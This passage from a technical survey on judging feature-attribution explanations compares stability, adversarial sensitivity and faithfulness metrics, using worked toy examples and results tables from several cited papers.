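| LIME | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Manna and Sett conclude that the gradient and integrated gradients are not sensitive enough, and that the other four methods do better. They describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and use the test mainly to reject unfaithful methods.

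The comparison did not include a random explainer, which would average about 0.5 under the formula used, well above the gradient and level with integrated gradients. The scores above 0.5 also need an explanation, because they mean that the ranking of the words partly reversed, while the argument implies only that it should change.

The likely reason is that these methods score each word's contribution to the predicted class. When the prediction flips between two classes, a word that supported the old label now counts against the new one, and its sign reverses even if the model treats it exactly as before. Suppose a model adds up these contributions to the label "positive" and one word changes:

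| | "funny" | "plot", then "story" | "dull" | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1.5 | +1.0 | −1.6 | +0.9 | Positive, 71% |
| Altered | +1.5 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −0.9 | Negative, 71% |

A method that always reports contributions to "positive" ranks the words in the same order both times, so its adversarial sensitivity is 0. A method that reports contributions to the predicted label reverses all the signs in the second row. Its order changes from "funny", "plot", "dull" to "dull", "story", "funny", so its adversarial sensitivity is 1. Both methods give the reader the same information about the model.

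The published results fit this account. LIME, SHAP and the two methods that multiply by the input scored lower on the news articles, which have four classes, and where the scores for one class are not the negative of those for another. On the film reviews, they scored highest when only names and numbers changed. That attack alters the text least, so the contributions should stay almost the same apart from their signs. The gradient scored lowest there, as it would if it measured only the size of each word's effect, which has no sign to reverse. However, the attack rarely succeeded on the film reviews, so those averages come from few pairs.

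Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, uses a more gradual requirement. The features whose removal changes the prediction most should also be the ones whose removal changes the explanation most. No label has to flip. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the image into patches of about 50 pixels and make 5,000 copies with random patches blacked out.
2. For each copy, record the change in the model's confidence, $\Delta P_i$, and the Spearman correlation $\rho_i$ between its explanation and the original one.
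3. Give each patch $k$ two totals over the copies that keep it: $\sum_i (1 - \Delta P_i) M_{ik}$ for the prediction and $\sum_i \rho_i M_{ik}$ for the explanation, where $M_{ik}$ is 1 if copy $i$ keeps patch $k$ and 0 if not.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two lists of totals.

A patch gets a high first total if the prediction tends to stay the same when the patch is kept, and a high second total if the explanation tends to stay the same. The final correlation is called the Sensitivity Consistency. Tan included a random explanation as a baseline, which should score 0 on average.

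On handwritten digits, every method except Grad-CAM averaged above 0.6. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes contributions backwards through the network, fell from an average of 0.609 on the digits to −0.012 on CIFAR-10. Also on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM averaged 0.052, and DeepLIFT had the highest average at 0.351. A version of the test that removes groups of the model's weights instead of image patches gave lower values. In that version, integrated gradients scored highest on the digits with 0.32, and Grad-CAM scored lowest with 0.14.

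Tan also asked 21 people to rate explanations of ImageNet photographs from 0 to 10. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM did well with the raters and on Sensitivity Consistency, while DeepLIFT did poorly on both. Tan takes this as a sign that the metric agrees with human intuition, but agreement with human raters is evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model. The results also show how much the ranking depends on the model and data, since DeepLIFT had led on CIFAR-10, where Grad-CAM was close to random.

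Tan acknowledges that blacking out patches creates unfamiliar inputs. Blacking out patches may also change some explanations automatically. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give a score of zero to any pixel that equals their baseline. If the baseline is black, blacking out a patch sets its scores to zero whatever the model does, so the explanation changes most when the patch had high scores. For these methods, the test is then close to an ordinary removal test, which measures whether removing high-scored patches lowers the model's confidence.

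*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies a related requirement to several models instead of several inputs. A Rashomon set is a group of models that predict about equally well but may work differently. One of the paper's measures counts how often, in pairs of models whose explanations agree on the top feature, changing that feature moves both predictions in the same direction.

These requirements differ from stability in the pairs of inputs they apply to. Most of the stability tests described earlier compare inputs with the same prediction and penalise a change in the explanation, whereas adversarial sensitivity compares inputs with different predictions and rewards a change. A method can satisfy both if its explanations are stable on each side of the decision boundary and change across it. The two conflict when a stability measure, such as Yeh and colleagues' max-sensitivity,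 does not require the predictions to match. A large difference between the explanations of two neighbouring inputs on opposite sides of the boundary then improves the adversarial sensitivity score and worsens the stability score. The plain gradient, which was among the most stable methods in Yin and colleagues' tests, came last in Manna and Sett's.

Manna and Sett criticise stability tests because a changed explanation may reflect a real change in the model's reasoning. Their own test has the reverse problem, since a changed label does not show how much of the reasoning changed. In the example above, the model treated two of the three words exactly as before.

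A method can also satisfy both requirements without explaining anything. For example, its explanations could reveal only the label, by ranking the words in their original order when the prediction is positive and in reverse order when it is negative. If the altered text has the same number of words, this method would have perfect stability between inputs with the same label and perfect adversarial sensitivity between inputs with different labels.

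## If an explanation is stable, must it be faithful?

No, a stable explanation can be wrong about the model, and a faithful one can change sharply between two nearly identical inputs. There is still a reasonable argument for treating instability as a warning sign. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, give the example of two patients with the same symptoms and similar demographics who receive the same diagnosis from a model. A clinician would expect the same factors to have led to both diagnoses, and would have reason to distrust two very different explanations.

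The argument rests on an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identified, that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs. If it does, a faithful explanation should change little between them, but a wrong explanation can be stable too. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) point out in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* that a method that gave the same explanation for every input, however wrong, would be perfectly stable. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a "vacuous constant explanation" gets the best possible score on their own metric, max-sensitivity.

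The assumption that similar inputs should have similar explanations is questionable. A model can switch from using one feature to using another after a very small change in the input, and a faithful explanation then has to change too.

### A faithful explanation that changes abruptly

Suppose a model outputs the larger of two features, $\max(a, b)$. At the input $(3.0, 2.9)$ the output is 3.0, and only $a$ affects it, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $(2.9, 3.0)$ the output is still 3.0, but only $b$ affects it, so the gradient is $(0, 1)$. The inputs are about 0.14 apart and the explanations about 1.41 apart, which gives a Lipschitz ratio of 10, even though both gradients are correct. A constant explanation of $(0.5, 0.5)$ has a ratio of 0, but it doesn't show that the output depends on a different feature at each input.

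Agarwal and colleagues divide by the change in output in one of their measures, which makes the faithful explanation look even worse. The output is the same at both points, so the denominator falls to the minimum the evaluator has set. With a minimum of 0.01 and plain changes instead of percentages in the numerator, the score is 141. Their hidden-layer version penalizes the explanation much less if the network computes the maximum as $b + \text{ReLU}(a - b)$. The unit $\text{ReLU}(a - b)$ drops from 0.1 to 0, a change of 100%, so the score is only about 1.4. Measuring changes inside the model can therefore reveal a switch that leaves the output unchanged.

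Minimal-perturbation sensitivity fails on this model for a different reason. Suppose the model predicts class 1 whenever $\max(a, b)$ is above 1. At $(3.0, 2.9)$, changing one feature alone cannot flip the prediction, because the other keeps the maximum at 2.9 or more. The prediction flips only when both features fall to about 1, a distance of 2.76. The test therefore gives the same result whether an explanation ranks $a$ or $b$ first, although $a$ alone sets the output.

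### When the model's reasoning changes

The max model is artificial, but real networks may also treat similar inputs differently. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that requiring an unchanged label is too weak a safeguard, because a label reduces a complicated calculation to one of a few classes. With two classes, even a model that reasoned at random would give both inputs the same label half the time. A changed explanation may therefore reflect a change in the model's reasoning, and the paper calls it a logic trap to assume the attribution method is at fault.

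To test this, Ju and colleagues needed a model whose reasoning they could observe without an attribution method. They trained one whose first part selects some of the words and whose second part predicts the label from those words alone. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the model selected 20% of the words and reached 85.6% accuracy. They then replaced words with synonyms, kept the label fixed, and searched for versions in which the model selected different words, counting a synonym as the same word as the original.

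When 10% of the words were replaced, 31.8% of the sentences had a version whose selected words did not overlap at all with the original selection. When 20% were replaced, 50.5% did. A faithful explanation of these predictions would have to change completely, which would lower its score on a stability test.

The paper's two tables of results conflict. Both are described as showing the average overlap between selections on SST-2, where 1 means identical selections. Both give 0.32 for 10% replacement, but for 20% one gives 0.18 and the other 0.51. The 0.18 is more plausible, because an attack that can replace more words should reduce the overlap further, as it did on a second dataset. The figures 0.32 and 0.51 also match the shares of sentences with no overlap, so the table with 0.51 probably reports those shares under the wrong description.

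The experiment shows that a model can keep its label while using different words, but it doesn't show how often ordinary models do so. A model that must discard 80% of the words may change which words it uses more easily than one that weighs them all. A different selection also might not mean a different reason, because the first part of the model reads the whole sentence. It could work out the label itself and then pick any words that lead the second part to the same answer.

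Laugel and colleagues describe a similar problem with counterfactual explanations. Two neighbouring inputs may be closest to different parts of the decision boundary, so their nearest counterfactuals lie in different directions. The boundary may also be irregular because the classifier is not robust. In both cases, the variation in the explanations reflects properties of the classifier.

### How much of a stability score is due to the model

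Several theorems link the stability of explanations to the smoothness of the target model. Khan and colleagues define an explainer's astuteness as the probability that, for two inputs within a distance $r$, the explanations are at most $\lambda$ times as far apart as the inputs. Suppose that the model's output changes by at most $L$ times the change in the input for a share $1 - \alpha$ of such pairs. They prove that the astuteness of exact SHAP is then at least $1 - \beta$ for

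$$\lambda = 2\sqrt[p]{d}\,L$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $p$ is the norm (2 for ordinary distance). The failure rate $\beta$ can be higher than $\alpha$ because SHAP also runs the model on inputs with some features set to zero, where the model may be less smooth. The paper gives similar theorems for occlusion and for RISE, which averages the model's output over random masks. In their experiments on simulated and real data, smoother models had more stable explanations.

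For the max model, $L$ is 1 and $d$ is 2, so $\lambda$ is about 2.8. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are $(1.55, 1.45)$ at the first input and $(1.45, 1.55)$ at the second, which gives a ratio of 1, compared with 10 for the gradient on the same model. Both explanations are correct, as in the investment example from the first section, so the difference in stability does not show which is more faithful.

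The guarantee is weak for large inputs. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, $\lambda$ is 448 times $L$. The guarantee also holds in only one direction, since a rough model may still have stable explanations.

The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient. The gradient's stability depends on the model's curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes with the input. Yeh and colleagues prove that if the curvature near an input is at most $L$, the gradient's max-sensitivity within radius $r$ is at most $Lr$. They also prove an upper limit on the gradient's infidelity that grows with $L^2$. If a model has no curvature, its gradient describes it perfectly and is perfectly stable. Lower curvature therefore tends to improve both scores, so a correlation between them across models doesn't show that stability causes faithfulness.

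*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) proposes reducing the curvature when computing the explanation by replacing each ReLU with softplus, a rounded version whose parameter $\beta$ (unrelated to the failure rate above) sets how sharp the corner is. In its experiments, lowering $\beta$ recovered the original explanation map from a manipulated image. The method needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad needs both for each noisy copy, and typically uses 10 to 50 copies.

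On the max model, written as $b + \text{ReLU}(a - b)$, the rounding has these effects:

| Version | Explanation at (3.0, 2.9) | Explanation at (2.9, 3.0) | Lipschitz ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 10 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 4.6 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.5 |

As $\beta$ falls, the explanation approaches the constant $(0.5, 0.5)$. Each row is the exact gradient of some model, but only the first is the gradient of the model that made the prediction.

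### Attempts to separate the method from the model

Ju and colleagues suggest two ways to make stability tests fairer. Evaluators could test attribution methods on models that resist adversarial attacks, because these models are more likely to reason similarly about similar inputs. Evaluators could also exclude low-confidence predictions, where the model's reasoning is more random.

Adversarial training, the usual way to make a model resistant to deliberately altered inputs, fits the model to such inputs. Yeh and colleagues report that it lowered both the max-sensitivity and the infidelity of gradient explanations. Their theoretical argument is weaker. They prove that the adversarial training loss is no more than the ordinary loss plus penalties for steep gradients and high curvature, and infer that reducing the adversarial loss in effect reduces the penalties, but the adversarial loss can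 be small even when the penalties are large.

Both suggestions should reduce the problem, but neither rules out the max model. Its output never changes by more than the input does, so it is already very robust. At a threshold of 1, an output of 3.0 is also far from the decision boundary, so an evaluator would have no reason to exclude the prediction. Results from robust models also may not apply to the ordinary models that people want to explain.

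Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, instead change the definition of similar inputs. They object that existing tests confuse weaknesses of the attribution method with weaknesses of the network. On one of their images, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel changed the label about half the time, and noise of at most 0.06 changed it 85% of the time. Their metric, Output Similarity-based Robustness, counts an altered image as similar only if it meets two conditions:

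$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

Here $F_y$ is the raw score for the predicted class, $x$ is the original image and $\tilde{x}$ is the altered one. The metric is the average L2 distance between the explanation of $x$ and those of similar images, so lower is better. To produce these images, the researchers train a separate generative network on about 1,500 copies of each original. This takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

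Kiourti and colleagues trained one good model and one bad model on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, the accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. Their new metric ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both models. Bhatt and colleagues' sensitivity measure gave different rankings, placing integrated gradients last for the good CIFAR-10 model and fourth for the bad one. Kiourti and colleagues take their metric's consistent ranking as evidence that it evaluates the attribution method separately from the model.

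The consistency could have other causes. The formula does not rescale the explanations, so a method whose scores are small would rank well on any model, and a constant explanation would always rank first. The experiments also weaken the new condition. The researchers deliberately chose a high $\delta$, so in practice the main limit on the raw score was the requirement that the label stay the same, which is the condition that Ju and colleagues criticise. Their example images use a $\delta$ of 5, enough to change the odds between two classes by a factor of about 148. The published training loss also falls to zero once the raw score has dropped by $\delta$ or more, so it pushes the images' raw scores away from the original score instead of keeping them close.

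A strict $\delta$ would not help with the max example, because the output is identical at both inputs. In the experiments, greater stability also did not go with greater faithfulness. Fidelity was measured as the correlation between the scores of random sets of features and the effect of removing them. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method on the new metric but had the lowest fidelity, below integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, which were both less stable.

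### When smoothing makes an explanation more faithful

If stability and faithfulness always conflicted, smoothing an explanation would always make it less faithful. Yeh and colleagues prove that this isn't so, at least for their own measure of unfaithfulness, infidelity:

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot \Phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

$I$ is a random change subtracted from the input, and $I \cdot \Phi(x)$ is the fall in output that the explanation predicts. The result depends on which changes the evaluator chooses, as the max model shows at $(3.0, 2.9)$:

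| Change to the input | Actual fall in output | Fall predicted by the gradient (1, 0) | Fall predicted by the constant (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ falls by 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| $b$ falls by 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| $a$ falls by 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| $b$ falls by 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the small changes, the gradient's infidelity is 0 and the constant's is about 0.0006. For the large ones, the gradient's is 1.8 and the constant's is 0.9. The gradient doesn't show that $b$ takes over as soon as $a$ falls by 0.1.

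The argument for stability is sound in a narrower form. Yeh and colleagues show that if an explanation is much more sensitive to the input than the model is, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. When $a$ falls by 2, the gradients at the two inputs predict falls of 2 and 0, but the actual falls are 0.1 and 0. The predictions differ by 2 and the actual falls by only 0.1, so at least one prediction must be wrong by 0.95 or more. Changes of 0.05 create no such conflict. An explanation that shifts abruptly can therefore be accurate for changes too small to cross the point where it shifts, but inaccurate for larger ones.

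A toy function from the same paper shows how smoothing can help. The function alternates between narrow bands where only $a$ affects the output and bands where only $b$ does. At $(20, 11.9)$ the output is 16 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, which suggests that $b$ is irrelevant. But raising $b$ to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Averaged over a very large region, the gradient is close to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which correctly predicts this increase of 2. A nearly constant explanation is informative here because the function rises at nearly constant rates over long distances.

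The general theorem compares the infidelity of a smoothed explanation $\Phi_k$ with the average infidelity of the original in the region of smoothing:

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \text{INFD}(\Phi, z)\, k(x, z)\, dz$$

The weights $k(x, z)$ determine how much each neighbour $z$ counts. $C_1$ is small if the model's response to the change $I$ varies little across the region compared with the size of the explanation's errors. $C_2$ is the squared average error divided by the average squared error. It is small if the explanations of neighbouring points err in opposite directions, so that averaging cancels their errors.

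Smoothing is guaranteed to help only if $C_2$ is less than $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$. If $C_1$ is 0.04, for example, $C_2$ must be below 0.6. The paper states the condition as $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, but when $C_1$ is above 0.25 the bound's denominator, $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$, is negative and the bound is meaningless. The bound also compares the smoothed explanation's infidelity with the average infidelity of the neighbours, which Yeh and colleagues say is usually very close to the infidelity at $x$.

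Some of their experimental results are as follows, with low values being better in every column:

| Explanation | MNIST, max-sensitivity | MNIST, infidelity | ImageNet, max-sensitivity | ImageNet, infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.56 | 2.38 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.28 | 1.89 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 1.88 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.26 | 1.72 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
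| Square | 0.24 | 0.46 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

Modest smoothing lowered both max-sensitivity and infidelity on the handwritten digits. On ImageNet it roughly halved max-sensitivity but hardly affected infidelity, so a large gain in stability brought almost no gain in faithfulness. The Square explanation minimises infidelity when square patches are removed from the input. Infidelity was computed here using the same removals, so Square has the lowest infidelity by design. On ImageNet it also had the highest max-sensitivity of all the methods tested, which made the most faithful explanation by these measures also the least stable.

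Subhash and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which smoothing drastically reduced faithfulness. The findings are compatible, because the outcome depends on the amount of smoothing and the definition of faithfulness. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) defines a faithful explanation as one that matches the gradient at every input. A perfectly stable explanation is the same at every input, so faithfulness and stability conflict unless the gradient never changes, which means the model is linear. If faithfulness is instead measured by infidelity for larger changes to the input, the gradient is not the best explanation, and another explanation can be both more faithful and more stable.

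*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduces MeTFA, a method that uses the median instead of the average. MeTFA scores each feature on many noisy copies of an input and tests whether the feature's median score is above a chosen threshold. If the true median were at or below the threshold, the feature would have at most a 50% chance of scoring above it on each copy. The chance of it doing so on nine or more of ten copies would be at most about 1%, so that result is good evidence that the feature matters. MeTFA can also calculate a confidence interval for the median and average the scores inside it to produce a smoothed explanation.

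A median can preserve an abrupt change that an average would blur. Suppose the noise on each feature of the max model has a standard deviation of 0.1. Around $(3.0, 2.9)$, $a$ is the larger feature in about 76% of the noisy copies, so the average gradient is about $(0.76, 0.24)$, but the median is still $(1, 0)$. With only ten copies, the test would usually be inconclusive.

Gan and colleagues state as an axiom that explanations should be similar when both the inputs and the outputs are similar. The max model violates this axiom. In their image experiments, MeTFA only slightly affected faithfulness on the original input but greatly improved "robust faithfulness", which they measure on noisy copies. MeTFA therefore mainly improves how well an explanation describes the model's behaviour across a neighbourhood of the input. This is useful if the input is noisy, but it isn't what someone asking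 about one exact prediction wants to know.

### Stable rankings of the wrong features

Stability between runs has the same limitation as stability between inputs. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run a method such as LIME or SHAP 50 times on the same input and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. They then measure how far two distributions $p$ and $q$ are apart:

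$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p, q)}{\int \max(p, q)}$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top-ranked features whose distributions are all at least a set distance apart, usually 0.9. For two bell-shaped distributions of equal width, a distance of 0.9 means the average scores are about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

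In an appendix, Conti and colleagues note that completely unfaithful methods can have the highest possible stability. If a method always gives features different arbitrary scores, such as 0.9 for one and 0.1 for another, the score distributions never overlap. A faithful method, however, gets a low stability score if the true importances are close together. The Shapley values of 1.55 and 1.45 in the max model would count as separate only if the standard deviation between runs was below about 0.037. In Conti and colleagues' experiments, SHAP had perfect separability on two datasets because its scores were practically identical in every run. Users can therefore expect a rerun to produce the same ranking, but that ranking could still be wrong.

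### Adding stability and faithfulness together

Neither stability nor faithfulness guarantees the other, and a score that combines them can hide which one an explanation lacks. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) defines a Trust Score of $\alpha R + \beta F$, where $R$ is robustness (stability under noise), $F$ is fidelity, and the weights are 0.5 each by default. With equal weights, a constant explanation with a robustness of 1 and a fidelity of 0.2 gets 0.6, the same score as an explanation with a robustness of 0.2 and a fidelity of 1.

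They applied the score to models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 83 features. One model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. SHAP's explanations of it had a robustness of 0.978, the highest in the study. But for some inputs, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added a tiny constant to each score before rescaling the scores to sum to 1. A blank explanation then gives all 83 features equal importance. If the explanation is still blank after they add the noise, the two match perfectly, so these constant explanations raised the robustness score.

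The fidelity half has a different problem. Ralinirina and colleagues describe a value near 1 as meaning that removing the top features noticeably changes the prediction, but their formula does the opposite:

$$F_k(x) = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus F_k})|}{|f(x)| + \epsilon}$$

Here $x_{\setminus F_k}$ is the input with its top $k$ features replaced by their averages. If the prediction doesn't change, the score is 1. For LIME on a neural network, replacing the top three features gave a fidelity of 0.984, which means the prediction changed by only about 1.6%. The paper nonetheless takes this score as a sign that these features are important. For SHAP on XGBoost, fidelity was 0.620 whether the researchers replaced 3 features or 82, so it can't be used to judge the feature ranking.

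Reversing the fidelity half, so that larger changes count as better, reorders the six original combinations of model and explainer:

| Model and explainer | Robustness | Published Trust Score | Score with fidelity reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.902 | 0.850 | 0.552 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.738 | 0.812 | 0.427 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.978 | 0.799 | 0.679 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.700 | 0.756 | 0.443 |
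| Neural network, SHAP | 0.694 | 0.729 | 0.465 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.658 | 0.640 | 0.518 |

The neural network with LIME falls from second place to last, and XGBoost with SHAP rises from third to first, even though its explanations are blank. The published totals all look plausible, and the problem is visible only in the separate components.

Tadesse and colleagues use a weighted sum to construct explanations instead of grading them. The user sets a weight for each property, and the method finds the scores that minimise the weighted sum of the losses. For the two inputs of the max model, equal weights on matching the gradient and on keeping the two explanations similar give $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$. More weight on similarity moves both towards $(0.5, 0.5)$. The weights make the compromise explicit, but a reader who sees only $(0.6, 0.4)$ may wrongly conclude that $b$ has an effect at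 the first input.

How much weight to give faithfulness and stability depends on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite a user study by Nofshin and colleagues in which people did better with faithful explanations when checking whether a model complied with rules, and better with stable ones when predicting what it would do in hypothetical cases. If evaluators publish the two scores separately, users can weight them for their own task.

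## Do the metrics agree with one another and with known answers?

The metrics agree only partly with one another and with known answers. Explanation methods that do well on minimal-perturbation sensitivity often do well on stability too, but removal-based scores tend to rank other methods higher. On some models, the best methods by one metric are among the worst by another. Researchers have also built tests in which they know, or can reasonably assume, which of two explanations is more faithful. Most of these tests cover only removal-based scores, and the few that cover stability metrics give conflicting results.

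### Three metrics on the same explanations

Yin and colleagues applied all three kinds of metric to the same explanations. They used two models, BERT and a BiLSTM (an older network that reads a text in both directions), and three datasets: sentences from film reviews (SST-2), Yelp reviews, and news articles about either world affairs or business (AGNews). For each dataset they explained 200 test examples and averaged the results over three training runs. These are the results for BERT on the film reviews:

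| Method | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sensitivity (low is good) | Stability (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.458 |
| Occlusion | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.604 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.729 |
| PGDInp | 0.390 | 0.560 | 0.605 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.853 |
| Plain gradient | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.850 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.820 | 0.351 |
| Gradient × input | 0.257 | 0.814 | 0.336 |
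| Random scores | 0.202 | 0.853 | −0.343 |

LIME ranks first on comprehensiveness but is one of the less stable methods. On the Yelp reviews its stability was 0.002, so in the worst case its rankings before and after a few synonym replacements were unrelated. VaPGD, which scores each word by how far a PGD search moves its embedding, ranks first on sensitivity and stability but fifth on comprehensiveness.

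The metrics disagree more for the BiLSTM. On the film reviews, VaPGD again led on sensitivity and stability, but its comprehensiveness was 0.229, compared with 0.609 for LIME and 0.162 for random scores. On the news articles, the plain gradient scored 0.061, just below random scores at 0.062. Both methods probably score low because they rate a word by the length of a vector, which has no sign. They can therefore give a high rank to words that count against the predicted label, and deleting those words raises that label's predicted probability.

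The next table gives Spearman correlations between metrics, calculated from the published averages. It covers the eight methods that Yin and colleagues ran on both models and leaves out random scores. A positive value means methods that do well on one metric tend to do well on the other.

| Model and dataset | Comprehensiveness and sensitivity | Comprehensiveness and stability | Sensitivity and stability |
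|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| BERT, Yelp | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| BERT, AGNews | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| BiLSTM, SST-2 | −0.74 | −0.52 | 0.38 |
| BiLSTM, Yelp | −0.50 | −0.24 | 0.54 |
| BiLSTM, AGNews | −0.50 | −0.26 | 0.26 |

Sensitivity and stability agree in every row, though sometimes weakly. Comprehensiveness agrees slightly with both on BERT and conflicts with both on the BiLSTM.

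Eight methods are too few for firm conclusions. Two unrelated rankings of eight items have a correlation beyond ±0.74 about one time in 20. The methods are also not independent, because VaPGD and the plain gradient are closely related and have similar scores throughout. Without these two, the correlation between sensitivity and stability on the film reviews falls from 0.81 to 0.54 for BERT, and from 0.38 to −0.49 for the BiLSTM. For BERT, all three pairs of metrics then have correlations between 0.49 and 0.60. The apparently close relationship between sensitivity and stability is therefore largely due to these two methods, which do well on both.

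The ranking also depends on how many words the test covers. On Yelp reviews, occlusion was best at finding a small set of influential words for BERT, by both comprehensiveness and sensitivity. As the set grew, integrated gradients overtook it on comprehensiveness and VaPGD on sensitivity.

Yin and colleagues advise choosing a method according to the notion of faithfulness that suits the task. They warn that someone who looks only at removal scores might not recognise that VaPGD is faithful. This warning assumes that sensitivity and stability measure faithfulness, which the comparison can't establish. They acknowledge that their metrics are imperfect, that a low stability score could be due to either the model or the explanation method, and that all their data is in English.

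*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* also finds that metrics disagree, in this case on tabular classification, which leaves users unsure which explanation to choose. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give an example from a single sentence, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Of four explanations, LIME's ranked last on sufficiency but first on a metric that counts how many top-ranked words must be removed before the predicted label changes. The explanation that ranked first on sufficiency ranked last on that metric. Both metrics work by removing words, so even metrics of the same family can conflict. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) notes that most publications don't report how their metric relates to others, and proposes a standard form for listing known agreements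 and disagreements.

### When a metric resembles the method it grades

VaPGD's lead on sensitivity is partly circular, because the method and the metric both use a PGD search. The method's search can change the whole sentence, while the metric's can change only the top-ranked words. The plain gradient has a similar advantage, since its ranking is the best possible one on this metric wherever the model is roughly linear, so VaPGD can improve on it only where the model is nonlinear. On the film reviews, VaPGD's lead for BERT was 0.542 to 0.546, which the paper's significance test does not mark as significant.

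Tuning may also have helped VaPGD. Yin and colleagues chose its search radius from four values based on performance on 50 development examples, but they don't say which metric they used. For LIME, they tuned only the number of altered copies it uses.

Removal tests have the same problem. Ju and colleagues call it a logic trap to use one attribution method as the ground truth for another. A metric that deletes the top-ranked words and records the fall in probability becomes an attribution method, called leave-one-out, when applied to one word at a time. Grading an explanation by deletion therefore measures how closely it resembles leave-one-out, which may not be faithful.

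They demonstrated this on BERT with leave-one-out and two other attribution methods. Marg replaces a word with likely alternatives suggested by a language model and averages the results. HEDGE scores a span of words by replacing everything else with a padding token. Each of the three won when the metric altered the text in a similar way:

| Method | Important words deleted (low is good) | Important words replaced (low is good) | Unimportant words padded (high is good) |
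|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.526 | 0.666 | 0.896 |
| Marg | 0.588 | 0.617 | 0.874 |
| HEDGE | 0.638 | 0.702 | 0.984 |

These scores are areas under a curve. For each kind of alteration, the same method also won on a related metric, which averages the change in probability. Researchers who introduce a new method can therefore make it win, even unintentionally, by choosing a test that favors it. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to compare attribution methods.

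The table doesn't fully support that conclusion. HEDGE ranks last under both deletion and replacement, so changing the type of alteration did not reverse the whole ranking. Padding the unimportant words also measures something closer to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness, and one explanation need not be best at both. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust a narrow win on a single metric.

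Image metrics show the same effect. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that metrics differ most in how they rank explanation methods when a metric works by the same mechanism as the method it evaluates. A primary cause was the similarity between occlusion, a method that covers parts of the image, and a metric that perturbs regions of it. The paper also warns that several metrics with similar mechanisms can create a false impression of consensus.

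Metrics should not necessarily agree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* distinguishes disagreements about what to measure from disagreements about how to measure it. If two metrics approximate the same quantity in different ways, checking whether their results converge can show which is at fault. But the paper argues that the common faithfulness metrics apply the same standard of accuracy to different claims about the model. If so, a low correlation between comprehensiveness and sensitivity does not show that either is wrong. To find out whether a metric tests its own claim well, an evaluator needs cases with known answers.

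### Words that a parser should need

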